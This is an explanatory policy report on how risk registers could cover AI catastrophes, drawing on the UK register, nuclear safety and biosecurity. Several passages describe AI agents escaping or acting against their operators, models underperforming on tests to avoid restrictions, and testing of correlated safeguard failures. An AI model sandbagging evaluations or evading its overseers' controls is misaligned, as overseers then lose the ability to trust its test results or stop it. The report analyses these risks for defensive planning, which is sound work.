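The UK's National Risk Register, last updated on July 14, 2026, lists 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. AI affects many of them, but the government treats AI itself mainly as a slow, long-term problem and analyses it in a separate document. Scenarios in which people lose control of AI are on a third list, which belonged to a department that no longer exists in the same form. This division works reasonably well for slow harms but badly for sudden ones.

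### How a risk gets its scores

The British register describes each risk as a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version that planners consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Even so, the pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The department or agency responsible for the risk estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do.

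The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains how departments estimate likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards, they use data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they assess the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Both methods produce a percentage, which then gets a score from 1 to 5. The bands are under 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and over 25 percent.

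The seven dimensions of impact are human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. In 2023 departments scored each one from 0 to 5 and combined the scores. Under the UK government's 2026 guide, the worst consequences drive the overall score, which should help it reflect harms that are not measured in deaths, such as a seizure of power.

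Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the results. In 2023 they looked for uncertain estimates and inconsistent scores, and each score got a confidence rating based on the evidence and assumptions behind it. Readers could see from a low rating that an estimate for an AI catastrophe was unreliable, but the rating would not change the risk's place in the ranking.

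### What the scales do to rare catastrophes

Excluding extreme outcomes can remove most of the expected harm from an estimate. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a utility would have a 99 percent chance of killing 100 people and a 1 percent chance of spreading to other services and killing 50,000. The expected toll is 99 + 500, or 599 deaths. A planner who excludes the second outcome as too unlikely plans for 100 deaths and leaves out five sixths of the expected toll.

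If a rare catastrophe does get its own entry, its likelihood will probably be in the lowest band, which includes both a risk of 1 in 600 and a risk of one in a million. For an event that would kill 50,000 people, those risks mean about 83 and 0.05 expected deaths respectively, yet both get a score of 1. The higher bands rise in fivefold steps, and it would take five bands of that size to cover the range from 0.2 percent down to one in a million. Publishing the estimated percentage next to the score would be simpler than adding those bands.

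The two assessment periods also mean that scores for attacks and accidents can't be compared directly. At a constant rate, a 4 percent likelihood over two years is about 10 percent over five. An attack assessed over two years would therefore score 3, while an equally frequent accident assessed over five would score 4. Someone comparing an AI-assisted attack on a water company with an AI fault at the same company would first have to convert one likelihood to the other's period.

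It is also unclear which period should apply to an AI agent that does something harmful while carrying out an innocent task. Nobody intended an attack, which suggests the five-year period for accidents, but the reason for using a two-year period, rapid change, also applies to AI. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued, the tasks would be about 28 times as long after two years and about 4,000 times as long after five. A five-year estimate would mostly be a guess about models not yet built, so two years seems the better choice.

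Secrecy can also hide a rare catastrophe. The 2023 edition grouped some sensitive risks and showed each group at the average of its members' scores. If one risk scored 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and another scored 3 for both, the group would appear at 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, which matches neither risk. Some AI-assisted attacks are likely to be sensitive enough to be grouped like this. Showing the highest impact in each group would warn readers better without revealing which scenario it came from.

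### Where AI appears

The British government's 2020 risk register included both acute and chronic risks. The government dropped chronic risks from its classified assessment in 2022, and so from the public register of 2023, and now assesses them separately. The 2023 register described AI as a risk that the government was still examining.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks and includes a chapter on AI. The analysis combines published evidence with workshops about possible futures, and maps how the risks affect one another. The AI chapter discusses biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and falling tax revenue, and warns of an arms race between countries. It also notes that leading AI models might help someone design a biological weapon, but does not mention loss of control.

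The analysis includes an exercise in which organisations choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and imagine how these might combine over 20 years or more. In the sample scenario, criminals use AI to design ransomware while a shortage of skilled staff leaves companies unable to defend themselves. The exercise is useful for finding links between risks, but it does not produce likelihoods that can be compared with those in the main register.

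AI can also change the estimates for acute risks. The UK government's guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate and make possible for less skilled attackers. At each register update, risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI interact with their own. In an earlier answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change*, a minister said only that policymakers were "encouraged" to consider such effects, so the requirement seems to have become stricter.

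Even so, the effect of AI may not show in the scores. If AI tripled the true likelihood of a cyberattack on water infrastructure, from 6 to 18 percent, the attack's score would still be 4.

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) did not answer directly but said the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had such scenarios in a separate AI risk register, which covered risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. That register does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check its estimates or see what the government plans to do.

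Five months later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the science and technology department with the business and trade department and moved responsibility for digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). It is unclear who now keeps the AI risk register.

The government's guide describes no new entries about AI agents acting against their operators' intentions. The table compares the eight AI catastrophes listed earlier with the closest risks in the British documents.

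| AI catastrophe | Closest British risk | What an AI register should add |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Biological attacks and "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen (acute) | A version in which an AI model makes up for missing expertise |
| Infrastructure attack | Cyberattacks, including on water and data infrastructure (acute) | How much AI adds to the likelihood |
| Loss of control | Scenarios in the separate AI risk register | A public estimate and a named owner |
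| Military escalation | Conventional attacks; nuclear miscalculation by other countries (acute) | A version that begins with wrong advice from an AI system |
| Seizure of power | Interference in democracy (acute); dominance of technology companies (chronic) | A takeover from inside the government or an AI company |
| Gradual loss of influence | Effects of AI (chronic) | A measurable condition that would count as the harm |
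| Simultaneous failure | Digital resilience failure (acute) | A fault in one AI model that many services use |
| Breakdown of trust | Disinformation (chronic); interference in democracy (acute) | A measure such as how many voters accept election results |

Most of the eight harms are fairly similar to an existing entry, but a seizure of power is not. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new entry on democracy covers attacks on election systems, intimidation of candidates and voters, leaks of sensitive information, and foreign interference. It would not cover a group that used AI to take control without an election.

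### The case for keeping AI separate

The UK government's main argument is that chronic risks need a different kind of response. If AI gradually reduced employment and tax revenue, there would be no single emergency to respond to, and ministers would have to change taxes, training or regulation instead. The government also argues that probability scores work less well for continuous harms spread through many systems, which seems right for the gradual loss of human influence.

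For sudden harms, the argument is that planners can prepare for consequences without listing every cause. The Cabinet Office describes the assessment as a representative rather than complete set of risks, which helps people plan for effects that many emergencies share. Hospitals without water need tankers whether an AI agent, a criminal or a burst main stopped the supply. Listing every possible cause would make the register much longer and might not change what anyone buys or practises.

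The new "digital resilience failure" entry draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and its effects include the loss of communications, emergency services, transport and banking. A faulty AI model used by many companies could do much the same damage, so a hospital that prepares for an IT outage is partly prepared for an AI failure too. Infosecurity Magazine gives the likelihood of a digital resilience failure as 1 percent to over 25 percent, and its impact as moderate to catastrophic. These ranges convey the uncertainty better than a single score would.

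However, preparing for shared consequences only helps if the plans are large enough. According to the government's guide, a water outage may overwhelm the standard response if it affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks. The example attack in this report would cut off four million people for six days. Prevention also depends on the cause, since replacing old pipes does not stop an AI agent from shutting down the pumps.

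### Why AI agents need an acute entry

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all reported incidents in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Narayan explained that people had given the agents a task and left them to work on it for hours or days with little or no further instruction. None of these incidents was a national emergency, but each happened suddenly, and a register would count it as a near miss or a warning about the early steps of a scenario.

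The government has since started planning for more serious incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are set up to handle, and that responding would take new expertise and capabilities. It lists loss of control among the risks to hospitals and utilities that new cybersecurity legislation might address.

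Under the 2023 method, a risk gets an additional scenario if the impacts would be substantially different or if it would require significantly different planning. By the government's own description, a major incident with AI agents would require such planning, which is hard to reconcile with leaving it out of the acute register.

The present arrangement also makes it hard to see how much danger AI adds overall. If AI raises the likelihood of cyberattacks, biological attacks and fraud, a different department is responsible for each risk, and each increase may be too small to change a score. Somebody should be responsible for the total and check that departments do not count the same AI-assisted attack twice.

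*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten weaknesses in Britain's AI safeguards, starting with the need to define the harms and decide which risks are acceptable. Officials would have to specify a harm to write a register entry for it, but the entry would not settle which risks are acceptable.

Ministers could point out that they are already acting on AI risks without an entry in the register. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said in March that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress in AI. By October, two trials had used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems. Officials were also working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and how organisations should report near misses. These measures are probably more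 valuable than a register entry. But without a stated scenario, nobody can tell how large an incident the plans should handle, or whether an exercise has shown that they would work.

One acute entry on AI would be a good start. It could describe AI agents that escape their operators' control, disrupt several essential services within a day, and can't be switched off without stopping other services people need. The entry should give a two-year likelihood as a range of percentages and name one owner. The slower effects of AI can stay in the chronic analysis.

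### Other ways to choose the risks

RAND's 2024 global catastrophic risk assessment for the US government included AI with five other hazards: nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. These are listed because they could cause global harm, however rarely they happen. A supervolcano erupts roughly once in tens of thousands of years, which would put it in the lowest British likelihood band.

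Choosing risks by severity makes AI much harder to overlook. But "AI" is a hazard, not a scenario, so an emergency planner would find an entry in the British risk register more useful.

Canada's first National Risk Profile, published in 2023, focused on earthquakes, wildfires and floods. Long records make these hazards easier to assess, and Canadians face them often enough to need good plans. But a country that starts with its best-documented hazards will be slow to add unprecedented ones, and it would not add AI catastrophes until one had happened.

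## What carries over from nuclear safety?

Physicists and nuclear engineers have spent eighty years trying to estimate and prevent disasters that had rarely or never happened, so people who plan for AI catastrophes often borrow from them. Some nuclear practices need little more than honest record-keeping, and AI companies could adopt them now, but others work only because of particular facts about atoms, pumps or uranium.

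### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

While physicists were designing the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the planet. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the case against this in 1946, a year after the first test. An essay from August 2026, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, explains their argument:

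1. They looked for the most dangerous reaction. This was nitrogen fusing with nitrogen, because the other main ingredients of air are more stable.
2. They exaggerated the energy it would produce. They assumed that every sufficiently violent collision caused fusion, and that every fusion released the largest possible amount of energy.
3. They compared this with the energy that hot air loses as its electrons give off radiation. The loss was always at least 1.6 times the gain, so the reaction would die out.
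4. They checked whether a bomb could even get near that narrow margin. It would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees, and the first bomb fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

The result is a safety factor, not a probability. But in 1959 Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, recalled that he would have accepted odds of disaster of at most three in a million, and that the calculated odds were slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who ran the project's theory division, denied that there was ever such a probability. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan asked Bethe whether he had thought about the danger during the test, and Bethe said he had been completely certain that the air would not ignite.

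Bethe was talking about the physics, in which ignition is either possible or not. A probability can still measure how likely the argument was to contain a mistake, and Ord and colleagues recommend correcting risk estimates for that chance. The 1946 report left open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. Bomb designers did make serious mistakes. The 1954 Castle Bravo test was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

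### A "Compton constant" for AI

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at MIT proposed a similar calculation for AI. They want developers to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to the Guardian report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk*. Tegmark calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. That is 300,000 times the limit Compton remembered, so a regulator who accepted both numbers would have to ban such systems.

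The bomb calculation worked under conditions that AI does not meet. Whenever the physicists were unsure of a number, they could substitute a worse one that physics still allowed, and the answer remained reassuring. Nobody knows the worst plausible value for how persuasive an AI system could be, or how good at finding flaws in its safeguards. If an analyst assumes that it always succeeds, the probability of escape is 100 percent, and the calculation is uninformative. Defining the AI as "all-powerful" makes this worse, because such a system could escape almost by definition. Whether a company met a single numerical limit would therefore depend mostly on the assumptions it had chosen.

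The method could still work for narrower claims that have a physical limit. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the only connection out of the data centre can carry 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the uncompressed weights over that connection would take at least 100 days. The entry would have to list the possibilities this leaves open, such as someone compressing the weights or carrying out a hard drive. But the limit is real, and a company can check it without predicting how an AI will behave.

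### The first estimates for reactors

Early American regulators checked whether a reactor could withstand certain assumed accidents. They had too little experience to calculate how likely an accident was, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1972 the government commissioned the first study to calculate that likelihood. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one official's doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

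The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years. It used event trees to trace thousands of possible accidents, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, based on data about pumps, pipes, valves and operators' mistakes. It estimated the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs.

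At that point, American reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, this record showed only that the chance of a melt was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The estimate was 300 times lower than that, and the difference came from the model.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a review commissioned by the regulator, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's estimate was too high or too low. But they were sure that its error bounds, a factor of five in either direction, were "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study had no good way to quantify failures with a shared cause. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. However, the study also left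 out the ability of staff to improvise their way out of an accident, which could have made its estimate too high.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, an industry reply, argued that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so the study's defenders and critics agreed that it had been overconfident.

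In January 1979 the regulator's chairman told Congress that the commission no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still supported using the method to compare designs and types of accident when there were enough data.

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a cooling malfunction and human error, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The 1975 study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were not acting on this. So the study was useful for finding weak points even though nobody could trust its estimate of the total risk. That is a good reason to draw event trees for AI scenarios, and to publish which step looks weakest, even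 when the final probability is little better than a guess.

### Predicted and observed core damage

The world's reactors have now run long enough to test the prediction, but the result depends on how people count accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* counts three significant accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, many of them at experimental reactors.

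| Count | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction in 1975 | | | 1 in 20,000 |
| World Nuclear Association's three accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same, with each Fukushima reactor counted | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Visualizing Energy's core melts | 10 | About 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

At the predicted rate, 20,000 reactor-years should produce one accident on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 8 percent, so the prediction was probably too optimistic for the world as a whole. But its stated range went up to 1 in 4,000, which covers the first two counts. The study was also about American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Visualizing Energy adds that most of its events happened in the industry's early years, so the present rate is probably lower.

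Accident rates are also a poor guide to severity. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that costly accidents had become rarer per reactor since the 1970s, but that Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 percent of the total damage from the 174 accidents in its database.

AI has no agreed equivalent of a reactor-year. A company might count hours of work by AI agents. If its agents worked for 10 million hours without escaping from their test environments, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one escape per 3.3 million hours. The company could still expect up to 300 escapes if it then ran the same agents for a billion hours. Reactors of similar design run for decades, which gives engineers time to learn from them, but if the company replaced its AI model, the old record might not apply at all.

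### How safe is safe enough?

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the regulator to explain how safe a reactor had to be. In 1986, the regulator answered that people living near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk". It quantified this by saying that a nearby resident's risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. The 1975 study had estimated an American's chance of dying in an accident at 1 in 1,600 a year, which would make the limit 1 in 1.6 million a year. The regulator set a similar goal for cancer.

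Engineers cannot observe such small risks, so the regulator also set targets for earlier steps in an accident. The chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the core is damaged, the containment building around it should fail less than one time in ten. Together, these targets allow a serious release about once in 100,000 reactor-years. The 1986 policy also included a stricter guideline of one in a million for a "large release" of radioactivity, but the regulator's staff spent years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993.

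The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses these goals to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough. It decided not to make them a condition for licensing individual plants because the estimates were too uncertain. The same approach would be sensible for AI. A regulator could set one target for how often agents escape their permitted environment and another for how often staff fail to stop an escaped agent within an hour. Separate targets would keep a company from relying entirely on prevention.

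The top-level goal would need to change for AI, though. It limits the risk to each person, and a reactor accident threatens mainly those nearby. If an AI system gave each of the world's 8 billion people a 1 in 1.6 million chance of death per year, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths a year. That could mean 5,000 separate deaths every year, or a 1 in 1.6 million chance each year of everyone dying at once. The risk to each person is the same in both cases, so AI would also need a limit on the chance of very large events.

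### Barriers that fail together

Nuclear plants rely on "defence in depth", which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Plants also have emergency cooling systems, and evacuation plans in case everything else fails.

Suppose two barriers each fail 1 time in 100. If they are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both:

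> Shared failures: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
>
> Separate failures that coincide: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081
>
> Total: 0.001081, or about 1 in 900

So the two barriers are about eleven times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent. Adding a third barrier with the same weakness hardly helps, because all three would still fail together about 1 time in 1,000, compared with one in a million if they were independent. Reducing the share of failures that have a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth helps much more, because the original two barriers would then fail together only about 1 time in 5,000.

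Such shared causes are often ordinary. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to some insulation. The fire burned through cables belonging to several safety systems, and staff kept the reactors cool with pumps meant for other jobs. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside electricity. The plant had plenty of backup generators, but the tsunami that followed reached and flooded most of them.

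AI safeguards can share weaknesses in the same way, for example when a second copy of a model checks whether the first should have refused a request. Testers can measure this by making 10,000 attempts to get past both safeguards and recording the results for each. If each fails 100 times and the failures are independent, both should fail on the same attempt about once. If both fail together 11 times, roughly a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared. Real attackers would do better than this test suggests, because they would look for the shared weakness and keep using it.

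The remedy is to build different kinds of barriers, such as a refusal by the model, a limit on what its account can do, and a person who must approve certain actions. The Federation of American Scientists recommends layered defences for AI that combine technical controls with resilience measures such as public health plans, which would still work if every model failed.

### False alarms

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. In the United States, a training program made warning screens show a full-scale Soviet attack in 1979, and a faulty computer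 chip produced more false warnings in 1980.

Analysts have used such cases in fault trees for accidental nuclear war. In an example with invented numbers, a serious false alarm happens once every five years, there is a 5 percent chance that it comes during a crisis, and leaders then launch missiles 10 percent of the time. The risk is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent a year. Records of past alarms give some evidence for the first number, but nobody has good evidence for the chance of launch. If that chance could be anything from 1 to 50 percent, the annual risk could be anything from 0.01 to 0.5 percent.

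People also disagree about what a near miss means. The 1983 alarm could show that the system worked, since Petrov, a trained officer, caught the error, or that the world was lucky he was on duty. A register can make this argument more precise by recording which barriers were left when each near miss stopped. In 1983, Petrov's superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch. An AI agent's escape that staff notice by chance is more worrying than an incident in which three working safeguards remained.

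The alarm also shows the value of independent evidence. Petrov could check the satellite warning against radar, which used different equipment to look for the same missiles. If an AI system combined both sources into a single warning, an officer might lose that check, even if the system were more accurate on average.

### Sharing incidents and scoring them

Near misses are useful only if other people hear about them. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Misled by their instruments, operators cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time. Nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake eighteen months later when the same kind of valve stuck open. The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American plants share reports and inspect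 one another.

Nuclear companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They also competed very little. AI companies have the same interest in avoiding a disaster, but they compete for the same customers, and a detailed incident report could reveal how a new model works or help someone suing the company. An AI incident reporting system would probably need a trusted body to remove such details, along with some legal protection for honest reports.

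According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, people outside the country where a nuclear accident happened often respond that they don't build or operate their reactors that way. AI developers could easily say the same about a rival's model. To avoid this, readers of an incident report should have to say which of their own barriers would have stopped the incident and whether they have tested that barrier.

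The nuclear industry also has a common severity scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. A logarithmic scale like this lets one list cover both small leaks and disasters. But Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at level 7, the maximum. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* calculates that Fukushima would need a level between 10 and 11 to match its cost. If each level is a tenfold increase, that is 1,000 to 10,000 times as severe as level 7. A scale for AI should have no maximum, since the largest events matter most in a register of catastrophes.

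### Why uranium is easier to inspect than software

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors weigh material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces to check for radioactive traces. They have something physical to count because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. For planning, the agency assumes a first bomb could take about 8 kilograms of plutonium. Making even that much requires large, specialised plants.

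Inspection has failed even under these favourable conditions. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. Treaties also depend on politics. New START, an arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

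AI weights are much harder to track than nuclear material. Someone can copy them perfectly onto a few hard drives without removing the original, and the copy gives off no radiation. Once a developer has published a model's weights, inspectors can no longer control who has them.

Computer chips are a better target for inspection. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and check their power use, but they could not tell from this what the chips were computing. The amount of computing needed for a dangerous model also keeps changing, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb has stayed much the same since 1945. If better methods halve the computing needed every year, a limit that catches every dangerous model today would have to be 32 times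 lower in five years. By then it might cover thousands of ordinary businesses. Inspecting chips could therefore allow time to build other defences, but it is unlikely to work permanently.

### The argument over the analogy

Tegmark thinks the comparison with the first bomb is close enough to justify requiring a calculation. Others use nuclear history more loosely. Angela Kellett, who began a career in nuclear nonproliferation, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI has "supercharged" the nuclear threat and other existential risks. On this view, AI mostly changes the speed and scale of existing dangers, so existing institutions can help. The federation's longer report on AI and global security also advises policymakers to ask which historical comparisons a proposal relies on.

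The analogy is weakest for risk assessment. Reactor engineers can test thousands of similar pumps and use the failure rate for years. An AI model has no comparable parts, and its developer may replace it within months. Some AI models have also underperformed on tests when a high score would bring restrictions, whereas a pump works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. Test results are therefore weaker evidence about AI than about reactors, and any risk estimates based on them need even wider ranges than Lewis and colleagues asked for.

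The most direct dispute in 2026 was over a comparison with the Manhattan Project. In a comment on an open letter about pacing AI development, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao said that competition with China could push people into "terribly excessive safety risks". Zhao compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists supposedly tested the bomb even though they thought it might ignite the atmosphere. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* replies that this is false, because the scientists had ruled out ignition with reasonable certainty before the test. However, it recommends copying their policy of exaggerating a danger wherever knowledge is uncertain.

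The essay seems right about the history, but Zhao's worry about arms races doesn't depend on that history. The Castle Bravo nuclear test would have been a better example. The United States was racing the Soviet Union to build hydrogen bombs, its scientists badly underestimated the size of the explosion, and fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

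## What carries over from biosecurity?

Biology is in some ways a closer precedent for AI than nuclear power is, because AI and biology share several problems. Nuclear engineers worry mostly about accidents, but biosecurity, which protects dangerous biological agents and information from theft and misuse, also has to stop people who are looking for a way around the controls. Dangerous biological information is easy to copy, and some experiments meant to prevent a pandemic could start one.

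### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. About 60 percent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus hardly ever spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, or that someone would recreate it.

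One critic was the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) traces his doubts to a drug-resistant flu that had spread around the world. Virologists had already tested one of its mutations in another flu strain and found that it crippled the virus, so the experiment was a poor guide to how the mutation would behave in nature.

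Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger in three steps:

1. High-security American laboratories had reported 4 accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year.
2. An infected worker would have a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting a pandemic. That makes the risk of a pandemic about 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year.
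3. A flu pandemic infects 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and this one might kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. With 7 billion people, that is about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths (the original article printed 2 million to 1.4 billion).

They estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per year of this work at a single laboratory. They also listed reasons why the estimate might be too high, such as extra precautions in specialised laboratories, or too low, such as weaker standards in some countries.

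Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015) that an infection would spread beyond the Rotterdam laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% | 2,000 |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000 |
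| Both together, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

Fouchier counted only viral infections, and the American records contained none. He then divided the risk by 10 for airtight cabinets and training, by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for antiviral drugs. For the second step, he divided by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets instead of people.

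Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* calls Fouchier's factor of 10 and his factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought drugs and vaccination would make a worker at most 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. Many workers in the original accident records had also been vaccinated, so Fouchier was partly counting that protection twice. Finding no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years also does not show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. By the rule of three, it could be as high as 0.15 percent a year, close to the 0.2 percent Lipsitch and Inglesby had started with.

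Their best objection was that most of Fouchier's safeguards protect only people inside the laboratory. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent out dangerous material they believed was safe, so the recipients had no reason to take precautions.

Fouchier was probably right that a specialised laboratory is safer than average, but his figure of 33 billion years is not credible. Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments applies to his estimate, as it does when an AI developer multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards. If there is a 1 percent chance that Fouchier's argument is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000 a year (the lowest of the critics' estimates), the total risk is about one in a million a year, or 33,000 times Fouchier's limit.

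### Safer experiments

Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, doubts that any calculation could have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. Fouchier dismissed the CDC accidents because they involved other pathogens or other kinds of laboratory, but critics thought the accidents showed that safety procedures fail in general. Rozell recommends "inherent safety", which means removing the hazard instead of guarding against it. In one of the CDC accidents, for example, staff could have used a harmless strain of anthrax.

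Lipsitch and Inglesby also wanted funders to compare each dangerous experiment with the safer research that the same money could pay for. A useful experiment can still be a bad choice if researchers could learn nearly as much from another one without the danger.

AI researchers face a similar choice when they train a model to deceive people, or test how well it can hack, in order to improve defences. Such experiments are already common, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that an escape is possible here too. The AI version of inherent safety is to use harmless substitute tasks or remove dangerous material from a model's training data. OpenAI filtered some material about biological and chemical weapons out of the training data for the open models it released in 2025. But a model that can search the internet may find the missing material, and anyone who has the weights can train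 it further.

### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause this work for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a system for reviewing such proposals, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

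During the funding pause, the government commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to study risks and benefits. Its 2016 report mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate how often accidents would cause outbreaks. It found that only some kinds of alteration would add much to the danger.

AI developers make a similar comparison when they test how much more a person can do with a new model than with existing tools. This method can miss a gradual rise in risk because the baseline moves with each new model. If each model makes an attacker 10 percent more likely to succeed than the previous one, every step looks small, but the attacker's chance of success is 2.6 times as high after ten models. An AI register should therefore keep a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools of 2022.

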